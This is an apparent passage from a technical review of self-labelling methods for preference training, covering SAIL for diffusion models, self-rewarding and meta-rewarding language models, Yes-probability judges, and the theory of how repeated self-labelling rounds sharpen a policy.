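The same idea works outside language. *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to diffusion models, which make images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. (A 2024 method for language models has the same name.) Calculating the probability that a diffusion model assigns to a finished image takes a lot of computation, so the method needs a substitute for the implicit reward.

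SAIL takes the finished image, adds random noise $\epsilon$ and has both the current model and the reference predict what the noise was. A model usually makes smaller errors on images that it considers likely. The implicit reward is therefore approximately

$$\hat r \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2\Big)$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the two predictions. If training has reduced the error on an image, that image gets a positive reward. The result depends on how much noise there is and on the random draw, so SAIL averages ten draws for each image.

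The rest resembles DICE. He, Fu and colleagues began with DPO on 50,000 pairs, about 6 percent of the usable pairs in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between images. In each later round, they generated eight images per prompt with the model, paired the image with the highest implicit reward with the one with the lowest, and added back some of the human-labelled pairs. The base models were Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, which are even older for their field than the language models above.

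The scores below are for SDXL on Pick-a-Pic's validation prompts and come from automatic models of human taste. Higher is better for each score, but the scales differ.

| Training | Labelled pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | None | 22.13 | 0.689 | 26.80 |
| DPO on the full dataset | 0.8 million | 22.59 | 0.934 | 27.27 |
| DPO on the seed pairs | 50,000 | 22.40 | 0.871 | 27.08 |
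| SAIL, two rounds | 50,000 | 22.51 | 0.984 | 27.32 |

SAIL roughly matched DPO on the full dataset, doing better on two of these measures and worse on the third. He, Fu and colleagues also ran one round on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an external model of visual appeal as the labeller. This raised the appeal score from 5.42 to 5.53, compared with 5.46 for self-labelling, but it improved ImageReward less and slightly lowered HPSv2. An external scorer that measures one quality tends to improve that quality. The implicit reward, which had learned from people's overall choices, improved all three measures.

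The human-labelled pairs were necessary for steady progress. With them, PickScore rose to 20.95 in the second round. When He, Fu and colleagues left them out of that round, it fell to 20.86, below its level after the first round. Images from different random seeds also became alike, and the model's implied preferences climbed above 90 percent as its accuracy in judging pairs declined.

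## What if the model is asked to judge its own responses?

A policy can also label its own responses by answering a written question about each one, such as whether it is helpful and correct. The policy assigns a probability to each possible answer, which is easy to confuse with the probability it assigns to the response itself.

### The probability of a response and the probability of a verdict

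Let $j(x,y)$ be a judging prompt that contains the original prompt $x$, the response $y$ and a question to answer with Yes or No. The two quantities are then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad v(x,y) = \frac{\pi(\text{Yes} \mid j(x,y))}{\pi(\text{Yes} \mid j(x,y)) + \pi(\text{No} \mid j(x,y))}$$

The response probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ measures how likely the model is to write the response, while the verdict $v$ is the model's assessment of it. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. A model might write "Canberra" with probability 0.6 and "It's Canberra" with probability 0.1, and still give both a 0.95 probability of Yes. Different phrasings of a good answer split the response probability between them, but each can get a high verdict. A verdict can also be a single token however long the response is. Changing the judging prompt from accuracy to safety may change $v$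 completely, while $\pi(y \mid x)$ stays the same.

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) derives a relation between a model's probability of giving a response and its judgment of whether that response is correct. The relation also depends on how likely the model would be to give the same response when asked for an incorrect one, which roughly reflects how common the string is. A common string can therefore have a high response probability even if the model would reject it as an answer. *RankAlign* (2025) measures how far the two signals agree by correlating their log-odds across a range of candidate answers.

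Papers don't always distinguish between a reward computed from the model's log-probabilities and a verdict the model writes when prompted. *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, for example, calls its log-probability reward an "LLM-as-a-Judge" reward, a term that usually refers to a prompted verdict. Its guarantees are therefore about log-probabilities rather than the written scores discussed below.

A model's verdicts on its own responses are useful for training if it can recognise good responses better than it can write them. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) expects this for many tasks but says that it depends on the problem. For example, a hash function turns an input into a short code, and it is very hard to find an input that produces a given code but easy to check a proposed one. If the task is just to compute the code, checking may be no easier than answering. *The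 Future of Facts* (2026) applies the distinction between answering and checking to factual questions, where a model may give a wrong answer, reject a correct one or accept a wrong one.

### Scores out of five

The best-known design comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They started with the Llama 2 70B base model and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Each round then went as follows:

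1. A fixed Llama 2 chat model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy scores each response from 0 to 5, after a short justification. It does this three times, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a training pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the new policy writes and judges the next set.

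Two rounds of DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9 to 15.4 and then 20.4 percent. These win rates are not adjusted for length, and the average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, so length probably explains some of the gain. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models by growing margins. The model improved little in mathematics and reasoning.

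The model also became a better judge. Yuan and colleagues compared its scores with human rankings of responses that it had not trained on:

| Model | Agreement with human rankings, pairs |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers and judging | 78.7 |
| After one round of DPO | 80.4 |
| After two rounds of DPO | 81.7 |

Most of the improvement came from people, before self-labelling began. To make the judging examples, Yuan and colleagues had a model write evaluations and kept only those whose scores ranked the responses as human annotators had. They also used another outside model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop each training run. The two rounds of DPO added 3 points of agreement without any new judging examples. They attribute this gain to the model getting better at following instructions in general.

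The wording of the judging prompt affected agreement more than either round of training did. The paper's prompt awards one point for each of five criteria. A different prompt, which described five levels of quality and asked the model to choose one, reduced the first model's agreement from 65.1 to 26.6 percent. That is below the roughly 50 percent expected from random guessing, so ties presumably counted as errors.

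### Too many fours

Small models often give responses the same score. *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the scoring method to Mistral-7B, using about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the model gave about 80 percent of the responses a 4.

If each response independently had an 80 percent chance of scoring 4, all four responses to a prompt would score 4 about 41 percent of the time, leaving no preferred response to train on. Two random responses would tie at least 64 percent of the time. Responses to the same prompt tend to be of similar quality, so the real figures may well be higher. The coarse scale also affected the prompted self-judge in the DICE experiments, which did worse than implicit rewards.

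Averaging repeated judgements breaks some ties. If the model gives one response a 5 on 20 percent of attempts and another a 5 on 10 percent, and otherwise gives each a 4, their averages approach 4.2 and 4.1. But this takes many samples to estimate probabilities the model has already computed. Using those probabilities directly gives a finer score.

### The probability of Yes

Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, do this with a method called Implicit Preference Optimization. It has nothing to do with the loss function also known as IPO, and despite its name it doesn't use the implicit reward. It has these steps:

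1. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
2. A separate classifier sorts the prompt into chat, code, mathematics or safety, each of which has its own judging question.
3. The policy reads the prompt, one response and the question, and the response's score is $v$, the normalised probability of Yes.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest scores become a training pair.
5. DPO trains the policy on all the pairs.

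Garg and colleagues ran this only once, so all the responses came from the starting model. They first tested the labels on RewardBench. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four categories.

| Judge | Probability of Yes | Score out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.1 | 17.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.7 | 49.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.6 | 54.4 |

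The last column exaggerates the difference. Garg and colleagues note that the five-point judge often gives both responses the same score, and they seem to count these ties as misses. A judge that tied on half the pairs and ranked the rest correctly would then score only 50. But a tie provides no label, so the finer score still has an advantage.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the question. When Garg and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions meant for other categories, its average accuracy fell from 77.7 to 58.4 percent. In mathematics it fell from 56.2 to 21.5 percent, far below chance, so the wrong question mostly reversed the ranking. They had chosen the questions by trying candidates on 50 labelled examples per category from RewardBench itself, so the method used some outside labels and the test was not entirely independent.

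Scores were much lower on RM-Bench, another test of labellers. Averaged across difficulty levels, the twelve small models tested scored 49 to 57 percent on code and 45 to 58 percent on mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 49 percent on mathematics, compared with 98 percent on RewardBench. It may have learned to recognise some surface feature of the better solutions in RewardBench rather than correct reasoning. Code was also hard for trained labellers. The Skywork reward model scored 52 percent on code and 65 percent on mathematics.

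For the training experiment, Garg and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct and 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They tested each model on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The AlpacaEval column shows results from an older version of the test, which has a weaker baseline. IFEval checks whether responses follow explicit instructions, such as a minimum length.

| Labeller | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Average of five |
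|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.0 | 40.1 | 50.8 |
| Score out of five | 69.6 | 29.3 | 48.0 |
| Skywork reward model | 77.4 | 31.7 | 53.1 |
| Probability of Yes | 78.2 | 39.2 | 54.4 |

(The paper gives the starting model's average as 53.5, but its five scores average 50.8.) On AlpacaEval, the probability of Yes beat the reward model by the equivalent of four answers out of 500, in a single run. This suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can label its own responses about as usefully as a trained reward model in this setting, though it is no evidence that either is better. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward model did better, averaging 14.9 against 13.2.

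### Verdicts as soft labels

After ranking the responses, Garg and colleagues discard the probabilities, and DPO treats every pair as equally certain. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, keep them as labels. For each prompt, their method does the following:

1. The current policy writes $K$ responses.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model compares each response with a blank one, which gives a rough ranking.
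3. The best response is paired with the worst, the second-best with the second-worst, and so on.
4. The frozen copy reads each pair and chooses A or B. The probability of its choosing the higher-ranked response, $p$, is the label.
5. The policy takes a gradient step, and the next prompt follows.

With $K = 21$, this takes 31 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 210. If $\hat p$ is the policy's implied preference for the higher-ranked response, computed from implicit rewards as in DPO, the loss on each pair is

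$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log \hat p \;-\; (1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

This works like SPA's label smoothing, except that every pair has its own target, $p$, instead of a fixed 0.9 for the least certain pairs. If the judge is 70 percent sure which response is better, training stops widening the gap between their implicit rewards once it reaches 0.85.

The paper's theory doesn't quite justify this label. Its target is the sigmoid of a difference between two probabilities, which must lie between 0.27 and 0.73, but the judge's probability of A or B can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The main reason to use the label is therefore the training results.

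Before it was trained to judge, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, did no better than chance, agreeing with human labels 45 percent of the time on helpfulness and 52 percent on summaries. Zhai and colleagues then trained it on judging examples made from human-labelled data. Agreement rose to 57 and 62 percent with 2 percent of the data, and to 70 and 71 percent with all of it. A reward model built from TinyLlama was less accurate than the trained judge at every amount of data.

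Those differences barely affected the quality of the trained policies. On summaries, the policy's average score under an outside reward model was 3.01 when the judge was trained on 2 percent of the data and 2.97 when it was trained on all of it. PPO with the TinyLlama reward model scored 1.82 and 2.78, respectively. The two methods differ in training algorithm as well as labeller. In a separate test, replacing the soft labels with ordinary win-or-lose labels made training ineffective, so the loss function probably accounts for part of the advantage.

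Mistral-7B-Instruct agreed with human labels on 67 percent of summary pairs from the start, without needing any judging examples. Zhai and colleagues then trained it on its own verdicts, using only 200 prompts with 21 responses each. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 95 percent of the time. They also found that the judge favoured longer responses and that outputs grew longer during training, so the 95 percent may partly reflect length.

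### Asking for a better response and a worse one

Xu, Liu and colleagues dispense with the judge. Since small models give most responses the same score, they ask the model to write responses of different quality instead:

1. The policy receives each prompt with an instruction to write a response worth 10 out of 10. This response becomes the winner.
2. It receives the same prompt with an instruction to write a good response worth some lower score, initially 3. This becomes the loser.
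3. The instructions are removed, and the policy trains on the original prompt with the two responses.
4. In the next round, the new policy writes both responses, and the requested score for the loser goes up.

Raising the lower score is meant to make the comparisons harder as the policy improves. The paper's description gives scores of 3, 5 and 9 over three rounds, but its results table and one of its figures give 3, 5 and 7.

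The starting models had already been trained with SimPO on preference data based on UltraFeedback, and the new rounds also used the SimPO loss. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 | 30.4 |
| Score out of five, three rounds | 19.7 | 27.0 |
| Contrasting requests, one round | 23.4 | 32.5 |
| Contrasting requests, three rounds | 25.9 | 34.5 |

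With the lower score fixed at 3, the Mistral-7B model finished at 23.7 instead of 25.9, so nearly all the progress after the first round depended on raising that score. Adding the request for a 10 to each test prompt, without further training, raised SimPO's win rate from 21.5 to 22.5, about half the gain from the first round of training, but lowered the MT-Bench score.

### Does the proof hold?

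Xu, Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the requested winners are better than the requested losers. They assume that every response has a true quality $f(x,y)$ and that the score $r$ associated with it is usually close to that quality. In the simplest version, with $\gamma$ controlling how close,

$$p(r \mid x,y) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma\,(f(x,y) - r)^2\big)$$

Bayes' theorem then gives the distribution of responses to a request for score $r$:

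$$\pi(y \mid x, r) \propto p(r \mid x,y)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If this is right, the conclusion follows easily. Write $\pi_{\mathrm{good}}$ for the responses to a request for the top score $R$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{bad}}$ for the responses to a request for a lower score $R_0$. Dividing one distribution by the other, the squared terms in $f$ cancel:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{good}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{bad}}(y \mid x)} \propto \exp\big(2\gamma\,(R - R_0)\,f(x,y)\big)$$

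The better a response is, the more the request for a top score favours it.

The proof's first assumption relies on the model's ability to judge responses, but according to the paper, small models lack this ability, which is why the method exists. A judge provides $p(r \mid x,y)$, the probability of a score given a response. Suppose the model gives 80 percent of responses a 4 whatever their quality, and picks its other scores at random. Then $p(r \mid x,y)$ doesn't depend on $y$, so both requests lead to the same distribution of responses and there is no gap to learn from.

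A model might still be able to write responses that match a requested score. It was trained on plenty of good and bad writing, and it doesn't need Bayes' theorem or its own judgments to imitate either. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested this by having an outside reward model, Starling-RM-7B, score responses that the starting policy wrote for different requested scores. Higher requested scores produced higher average rewards. This supports the method better than the proof does, although an average doesn't show how many individual pairs are labelled correctly.

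If one response comes from each distribution, the log-odds that a given one is the winner equal the difference between the two responses' values of $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{good}}/\pi_{\mathrm{bad}})$. This is the Bradley-Terry model with that log ratio as the reward. Training with the DPO loss would therefore teach the policy to prefer whatever distinguishes its attempts at a 10 from its attempts at a 3, including style. For example, Xu, Liu and colleagues had to filter out responses that began by announcing a 10-point answer. Under their assumptions, raising $R_0$ also shrinks the reward gap, so more of the later labels should be wrong.

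### Training the model to judge

Another way to address poor judging is to train the model to judge better. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) added a third role to the self-rewarding loop, so that the model writes responses, judges them and then judges its own judgements. They started from a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples and used 5,000 prompts in each of four rounds.

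The model wrote seven responses to each prompt and scored each one 11 times, for a total of 385,000 judgements a round. To limit length, Wu and colleagues chose the shortest of the responses near the top score as the winner and the longest of those near the bottom as the loser. To train the judge for each prompt, they used the response whose 11 scores varied most. The model compared its judgements of that response two at a time, in both orders, and they used the results to give each judgement an Elo rating. The highest- and lowest-rated judgements formed a DPO pair.

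The table compares this with the same procedure without judge training. Win rates are length-controlled and come from AlpacaEval 2. To measure how well each model judges, Wu and colleagues had it pick the best and worst of seven responses by the original Llama model, then counted how often GPT-4 agreed about which of the two was better.

| Round | Win rate, no judge training | Win rate, judge training | Agreement, no judge training | Agreement, judge training |
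|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 55.2 | 60.1 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 54.9 | 61.6 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 61.1 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |

The version with judge training finished 4 points ahead of the version without it on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard it led by 29.1 to 27.3, with margins of error of about 2 points on each score. But the gains don't closely follow the quality of the judge. Each round's model labels the data for the next round, and the two versions differed most in judging after round two, so the effect should have shown up in round three. In that round, the version without judge training improved more. Its disadvantage appeared in round four, when its labeller was only about 2 points behind.

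Neither judge was very accurate. On 170 pairs of responses where GPT-4 had preferred the same one in both orders, the final model with judge training agreed with GPT-4 57 percent of the time, and the one without it 53 percent. The training labels were probably more reliable, since they compared responses ranked near the top and bottom of seven.

Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds because it developed biases. When comparing two judgements with different scores, the model preferred the one with the higher score 63 percent of the time in the first round and 98 percent in the second. Average scores rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which made good responses harder to tell apart. The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75, although the prompt specified whole numbers, and this restored some of the distinctions between responses.

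### What newer models change

Later work weakens the claim that small models can't judge their own responses. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on open-ended questions with different judges, including the model itself. On four benchmarks, the model did nearly as well with itself as the judge as it did with judges of 7, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The method turns each verdict into more detailed rewards, so it gets more information from a judge than a score out of five does. The result doesn't prove that the small judge is accurate, since the method may gain little from a better one.

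Stronger models often judge better, but their judging doesn't improve at the same rate as their answering. *UQ* (2025) tested models on answers written by other models and found that the gap between validating and answering generally widened as models became more capable. The trend was noisy, and OpenAI's o3 was better at validating than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it was not better at answering. It is also easier to score well on validation when most answers are wrong, because a model that rejects every answer will usually be right.

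A model can also judge each step of its response instead of the whole. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) does this for mathematics, and *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) has an agent label each of its actions as negative, neutral or positive. Judging one step is a narrower task, but a mistake may not become apparent until several steps later.

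Several recent methods combine the model's verdicts with outside evidence. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model that reasons about audio compares its own solutions in pairs. Each solution earns a reward for a correct final answer, plus a weighted reward for the share of comparisons it wins. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) also trains the judging, using known answers to reward the model when its verdict on its final answer is correct. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) has no known answers, so it gives the model one response from a stronger teacher as an example of a good answer before the model judges its own responses. It argues that signals from the model alone are often unstable and prone to drift.

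*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, describes Self-Taught Evaluators, a 2024 method for training a judge without human verdicts. Like Xu, Liu and colleagues' method, it constructs a good response and a deliberately worse one, but it uses the pair to train the judge. The model reasons about which response is better, and it is trained only on reasoning that reaches the intended verdict. This gives the judge a target other than its own judgement, provided that the response meant to be worse really is.

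## How can a model improve on labels it made itself?

A policy that labels its own responses gets no new evidence about which answers are good. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) relates this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. Whatever a policy computes from its own probabilities was therefore already in its weights. Yet DICE, SPA and prompted self-judging all raised win rates.

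Huang and colleagues argue that a model's probabilities can contain information that its ordinary samples don't show. Suppose a policy writes a good response 55 percent of the time and a bad one 45 percent of the time. Comparing their probabilities always ranks the two correctly, but sampling still produces the bad one almost half the time. Training on that ranking can make the good response more common without teaching the policy anything new. In an ideal case, we can calculate exactly how much more common DPO makes it.

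### Applying the seed reward again

Call the model before any preference training $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$, and suppose that a first round of DPO on outside labels reaches its exact optimum for a reward $r$. The resulting policy is

$$\pi_0(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y \mid x)\, w(x,y), \qquad w(x,y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The policy then labels new pairs with a score $s_t$ computed from its own probabilities. Four assumptions make the next step exact. Each label is soft, meaning that it is the probability $\sigma(s_t(x,y_1) - s_t(x,y_2))$ and not a simple win or loss. There are enough pairs to cover every response. The value of $\beta$ stays the same, and the loss uses the previous policy as its reference, as it does in both DICE and SPA. The loss is then lowest when the new policy's implied preferences match the labels, which gives

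$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_t(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

DICE scores responses by how much the last round changed their probability. In the first round of self-labelling, that score is $\beta \log(\pi_0/\pi_{\mathrm{init}})$, which equals $r$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Training multiplies the policy by $w$ a second time. The latest change is now $w$ again, so the next round multiplies by $w$ once more. SPA always measures change from the initial model. Its first score is also $r$, but its second is $2r$ and its third is $4r$. After $t$ rounds of self-labelling, the two methods therefore reach

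$$\pi_t^{\mathrm{DICE}} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{init}}\, w^{\,t+1}, \qquad \pi_t^{\mathrm{SPA}} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{init}}\, w^{\,2^t}$$

Raising $w$ to the power $k$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $k$, as when BPO replaces the reference model each round. In the ideal case, self-labelling therefore amounts to weakening the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, three rounds of SPA have the same target as one round of DPO on the outside labels with $\beta = 0.0125$.

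SPA uses extrapolated logits to find uncertain labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues note that extrapolating by $\lambda$ approximates a model trained with a KL term smaller by a factor of $1+\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, this is the same target as one round of self-labelling, apart from the rescaling at each token, and reaching it requires no training.

The reference model has to change for any of this to happen. If the loss kept $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ as its reference and the soft labels came from the implicit reward against that same model, the policy's implied preferences would already equal the labels. Every gradient would then be zero on average, and the policy would not change.

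### An example with three responses

Suppose the initial model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The outside labels favour the second response, and seed training doubles its weight relative to the others. For the last row, we ignore the labels and square the initial probabilities.

| Policy | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After seed training | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
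| One round of self-labelling, DICE or SPA | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Two rounds, DICE | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Two rounds, SPA | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Initial probabilities squared | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

Self-labelling has made the policy much better if the second response really is the best, but much worse if the labels favoured it only because it was long. The implicit reward ranks the responses in the same order after every round, so self-labelling never corrects a mistake in the seed reward.

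A simple condition decides which way things go. Let $q(x,y)$ be the true quality of a response, and let $k$ be the power of $w$, treated as a number that can increase smoothly. The average quality of the policy's responses to a prompt then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dk}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}\big(q\big) = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_k}\big(q,\, \log w\big)$$

Self-labelling therefore helps as long as the seed reward correlates positively with quality among the responses the policy currently writes. The correlation can be positive at first and turn negative later. For example, a seed reward might score decent answers above poor ones but also score the padded version of a decent answer above the concise one. Early rounds would then remove the poor answers, and later rounds would add padding.

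Further rounds can't improve the original RLHF objective, even if the seed reward is perfect, because seed training has already found the best balance between reward and KL divergence. In the example, the average reward grows with each round, but the objective, in units of $\beta$, falls from 0.26 after seed training to 0.20 after one DICE-style round and 0.06 after two. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 don't penalize KL divergence, so a policy can score higher on them even as the objective falls. Developers may also want the extra rounds if the original $\beta$ was larger than necessary.

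In the limit of many rounds, the penalty disappears and the policy gives only the response with the highest seed reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this outcome "preference collapse" and notes that such a policy ignores minority preferences.

### What the ideal case leaves out

DICE and SPA mostly use hard labels, which push the policy further than the formula predicts. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the odds of one response relative to another corresponds to an implied preference of only 52 percent. A hard label replaces that figure with 100 percent, whereas a soft label would keep it. No finite change in the relative odds can bring the implied preference to 100 percent, so the length of training determines how far the policy moves. (*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar problem with outside labels, which DPO treats as certain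 even where human judgements vary.) SPA's smoothed labels set the target at 90 percent instead, but with $\beta = 0.1$, reaching it means changing the relative odds by a factor of about 3.5 billion.

In the ideal case, the source of the new pairs also shouldn't matter. Training again on the original outside labels, with the latest policy as the reference, multiplies by $w$ each time, just as DICE does. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods. After two more rounds on the old UltraFeedback pairs, with a new reference for each round, their Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 22.50 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.55 percent for DICE. Zephyr's win rate fell to 4.58 percent on the old pairs. They tried $\beta$ values of 0.1 and 0.01 with each method, so a weaker penalty on the old pairs was not enough to match DICE.

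Much of the advantage must therefore come from things the formula leaves out. The old pairs contain few responses like those the policy now writes, and training on them repeatedly risks overfitting. DICE's length penalty also accounted for about half of the first-round gain in the main Zephyr run. The penalty adds a small piece of information from outside the policy, the developers' decision that winners and losers should be equally long on average.

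In SPA, the seed labels cover only 2,000 prompts. The derivation assumes that seed training has already given every response to every prompt its correct weight, and 2,000 pairs can't do that. After seed training, the policy may be able to rank two responses to a new prompt even though the way it answers that prompt hasn't changed much. The later rounds can then use these rankings to train the policy on tens of thousands of new prompts. They add no information about preferences, but they train the policy to apply what it learned from the seed labels when it answers those prompts.

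### Raw likelihood and the model's favourite

The result is different when the score is the response's log-probability. Keep the convention used so far, in which $\beta$ multiplies the KL term in the objective and the log ratio in the loss. With $s_t = \log \pi_t$, the ideal update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

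With $\beta = 1$ the update squares the probabilities, as in the last row of the table. With $\beta = 0.1$ it raises them to the 11th power, which would take the first response's probability from 0.5 to 0.996 in one round. The implicit reward already contains a factor of $\beta$, so using it avoids this sensitivity to $\beta$.

Labelling with raw likelihood amplifies whatever the model is already likely to produce, including anything it learned from seed labels. In the example, the second response is the most likely one after seed training, so raw likelihood would rank it first too. But if the seed labels had multiplied its weight by only 1.5, the first response would still be slightly more likely, at 0.43 to 0.39. A round with raw likelihood squares these probabilities, which gives 0.51 and 0.41 once renormalised and widens the first response's lead. A round with the implicit reward instead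 gives 0.36 and 0.49, which puts the second response ahead. A weak preference from the seed labels can therefore survive only if the labeller subtracts the log-likelihoods the model had before seed training.

Huang and colleagues call this kind of self-improvement sharpening. A sharpened model concentrates its probability on the responses that score highest under a "self-reward", meaning any score computed from the model alone. Their theory uses the model's log-probability for a response as the simplest example, but the definition also covers verdicts the model gives when prompted to judge a response.

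Sharpening resembles sampling at a low temperature, but low-temperature sampling works one token at a time. Suppose a response can begin with token A, at probability 0.6, or token B, at 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, and after B there is only one. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, starts with A and produces a response whose probability is 0.2, even though the response starting with B has probability 0.4. Finding a model's most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known, but computing the probability of a given response is easy. Huang and colleagues see this difference as one way a model can contain knowledge that is hard to extract by sampling.

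They analyse two ways to train it into the model. One samples $N$ responses to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the most likely one. The other samples pairs of responses and uses a DPO-style loss that fits the difference between their implicit rewards to the difference between their log-probabilities. The second method has trouble when the top two responses are almost equally likely, because their rewards are almost the same. If their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.29, the policy has to raise them to about the 65th power to make the first response nine times as likely as the second.

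Both ways depend on how often the model writes its own favourite response. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the likeliest response to prompt $x$. For a single prompt, this is the average number of attempts until $y^*$ appears. Huang and colleagues also prove that a version of DPO with a bonus for exploring unusual responses can avoid this dependence in favourable cases. One is the simplified class of models with fixed features that Kim, Yun and colleagues used in their analysis of online DPO. There, raising the distribution to a power only multiplies every weight by the same number, so a learner can work out the sharpened model without ever having sampled its favourite.

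### What repeated rounds guarantee

Huang and colleagues' theory covers one round of training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends it to many rounds, with log-probability as the reward and the previous policy as the reference. Its objective has $1/\beta$ in front of the KL term, but its loss has $\beta$ in front of the log ratio, so a small $\beta$ has opposite effects in the two. The main theorem requires a small $\beta$ to concentrate the policy, so the intended version must be the loss, which also matches the convention above.

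The paper measures the starting model by its policy condition number, $\kappa_0$, the same quantity as $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. This number can be very large for ordinary text. If the top token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole response has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, and the condition number is about 38,000.

A round fails on a prompt, in the paper's terms, if the new policy still gives its own top response a probability of one half or less. Above one half, greedy decoding always finds that response, and below it, greedy decoding can miss it. With $n$ samples and a set $\Pi$ of possible models, the paper proves that in the hardest cases any method's failure rate after one round is at least about

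$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Ignoring the logarithm and constants, a condition number of 38,000 would take 3.8 million samples to bring this down to 10 percent.

The result for $T$ rounds allows any threshold $1-\delta$ for the top response's probability. It bounds the failure rate by roughly

$$\frac{a + b_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}}, \qquad a = c^{-1/2}, \qquad b_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

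The term $b_T$ contains the starting model's condition number and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while $a$ stays the same. According to the paper, this is why self-rewarding works over repeated rounds even when the starting model is too poor for a single round to succeed.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The first, realisability, is that some model in $\Pi$ matches the ideal update exactly. The second is that the top response to every prompt has a probability of at least $c$, the minimum confidence, in every round. The third is that the log-probability of the top response always exceeds the runner-up's by at least a margin $\gamma$.

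The minimum confidence removes most of the promised benefit of repeated rounds. The starting model must also meet the minimum $c$, so $\kappa_0$ can't be larger than $1/c$. The term that the rounds remove is therefore never larger than the term that stays, so even infinitely many rounds can at most halve the bound. For the 100-token example, $1/\sqrt{c}$ is at least 194. With 10,000 pairs per round, and leaving out $\gamma$, $\delta$ and the constants, the term that stays is 1.9, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 1. Each extra round would shrink the other term by about 19 percent.

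This is only an upper bound, and real confidence may rise much faster. It does in the ideal case, because the powers from successive rounds multiply. Three rounds at $\beta = 1$ raise the initial probabilities to the 8th power and give the first response in the example a probability of 0.98.

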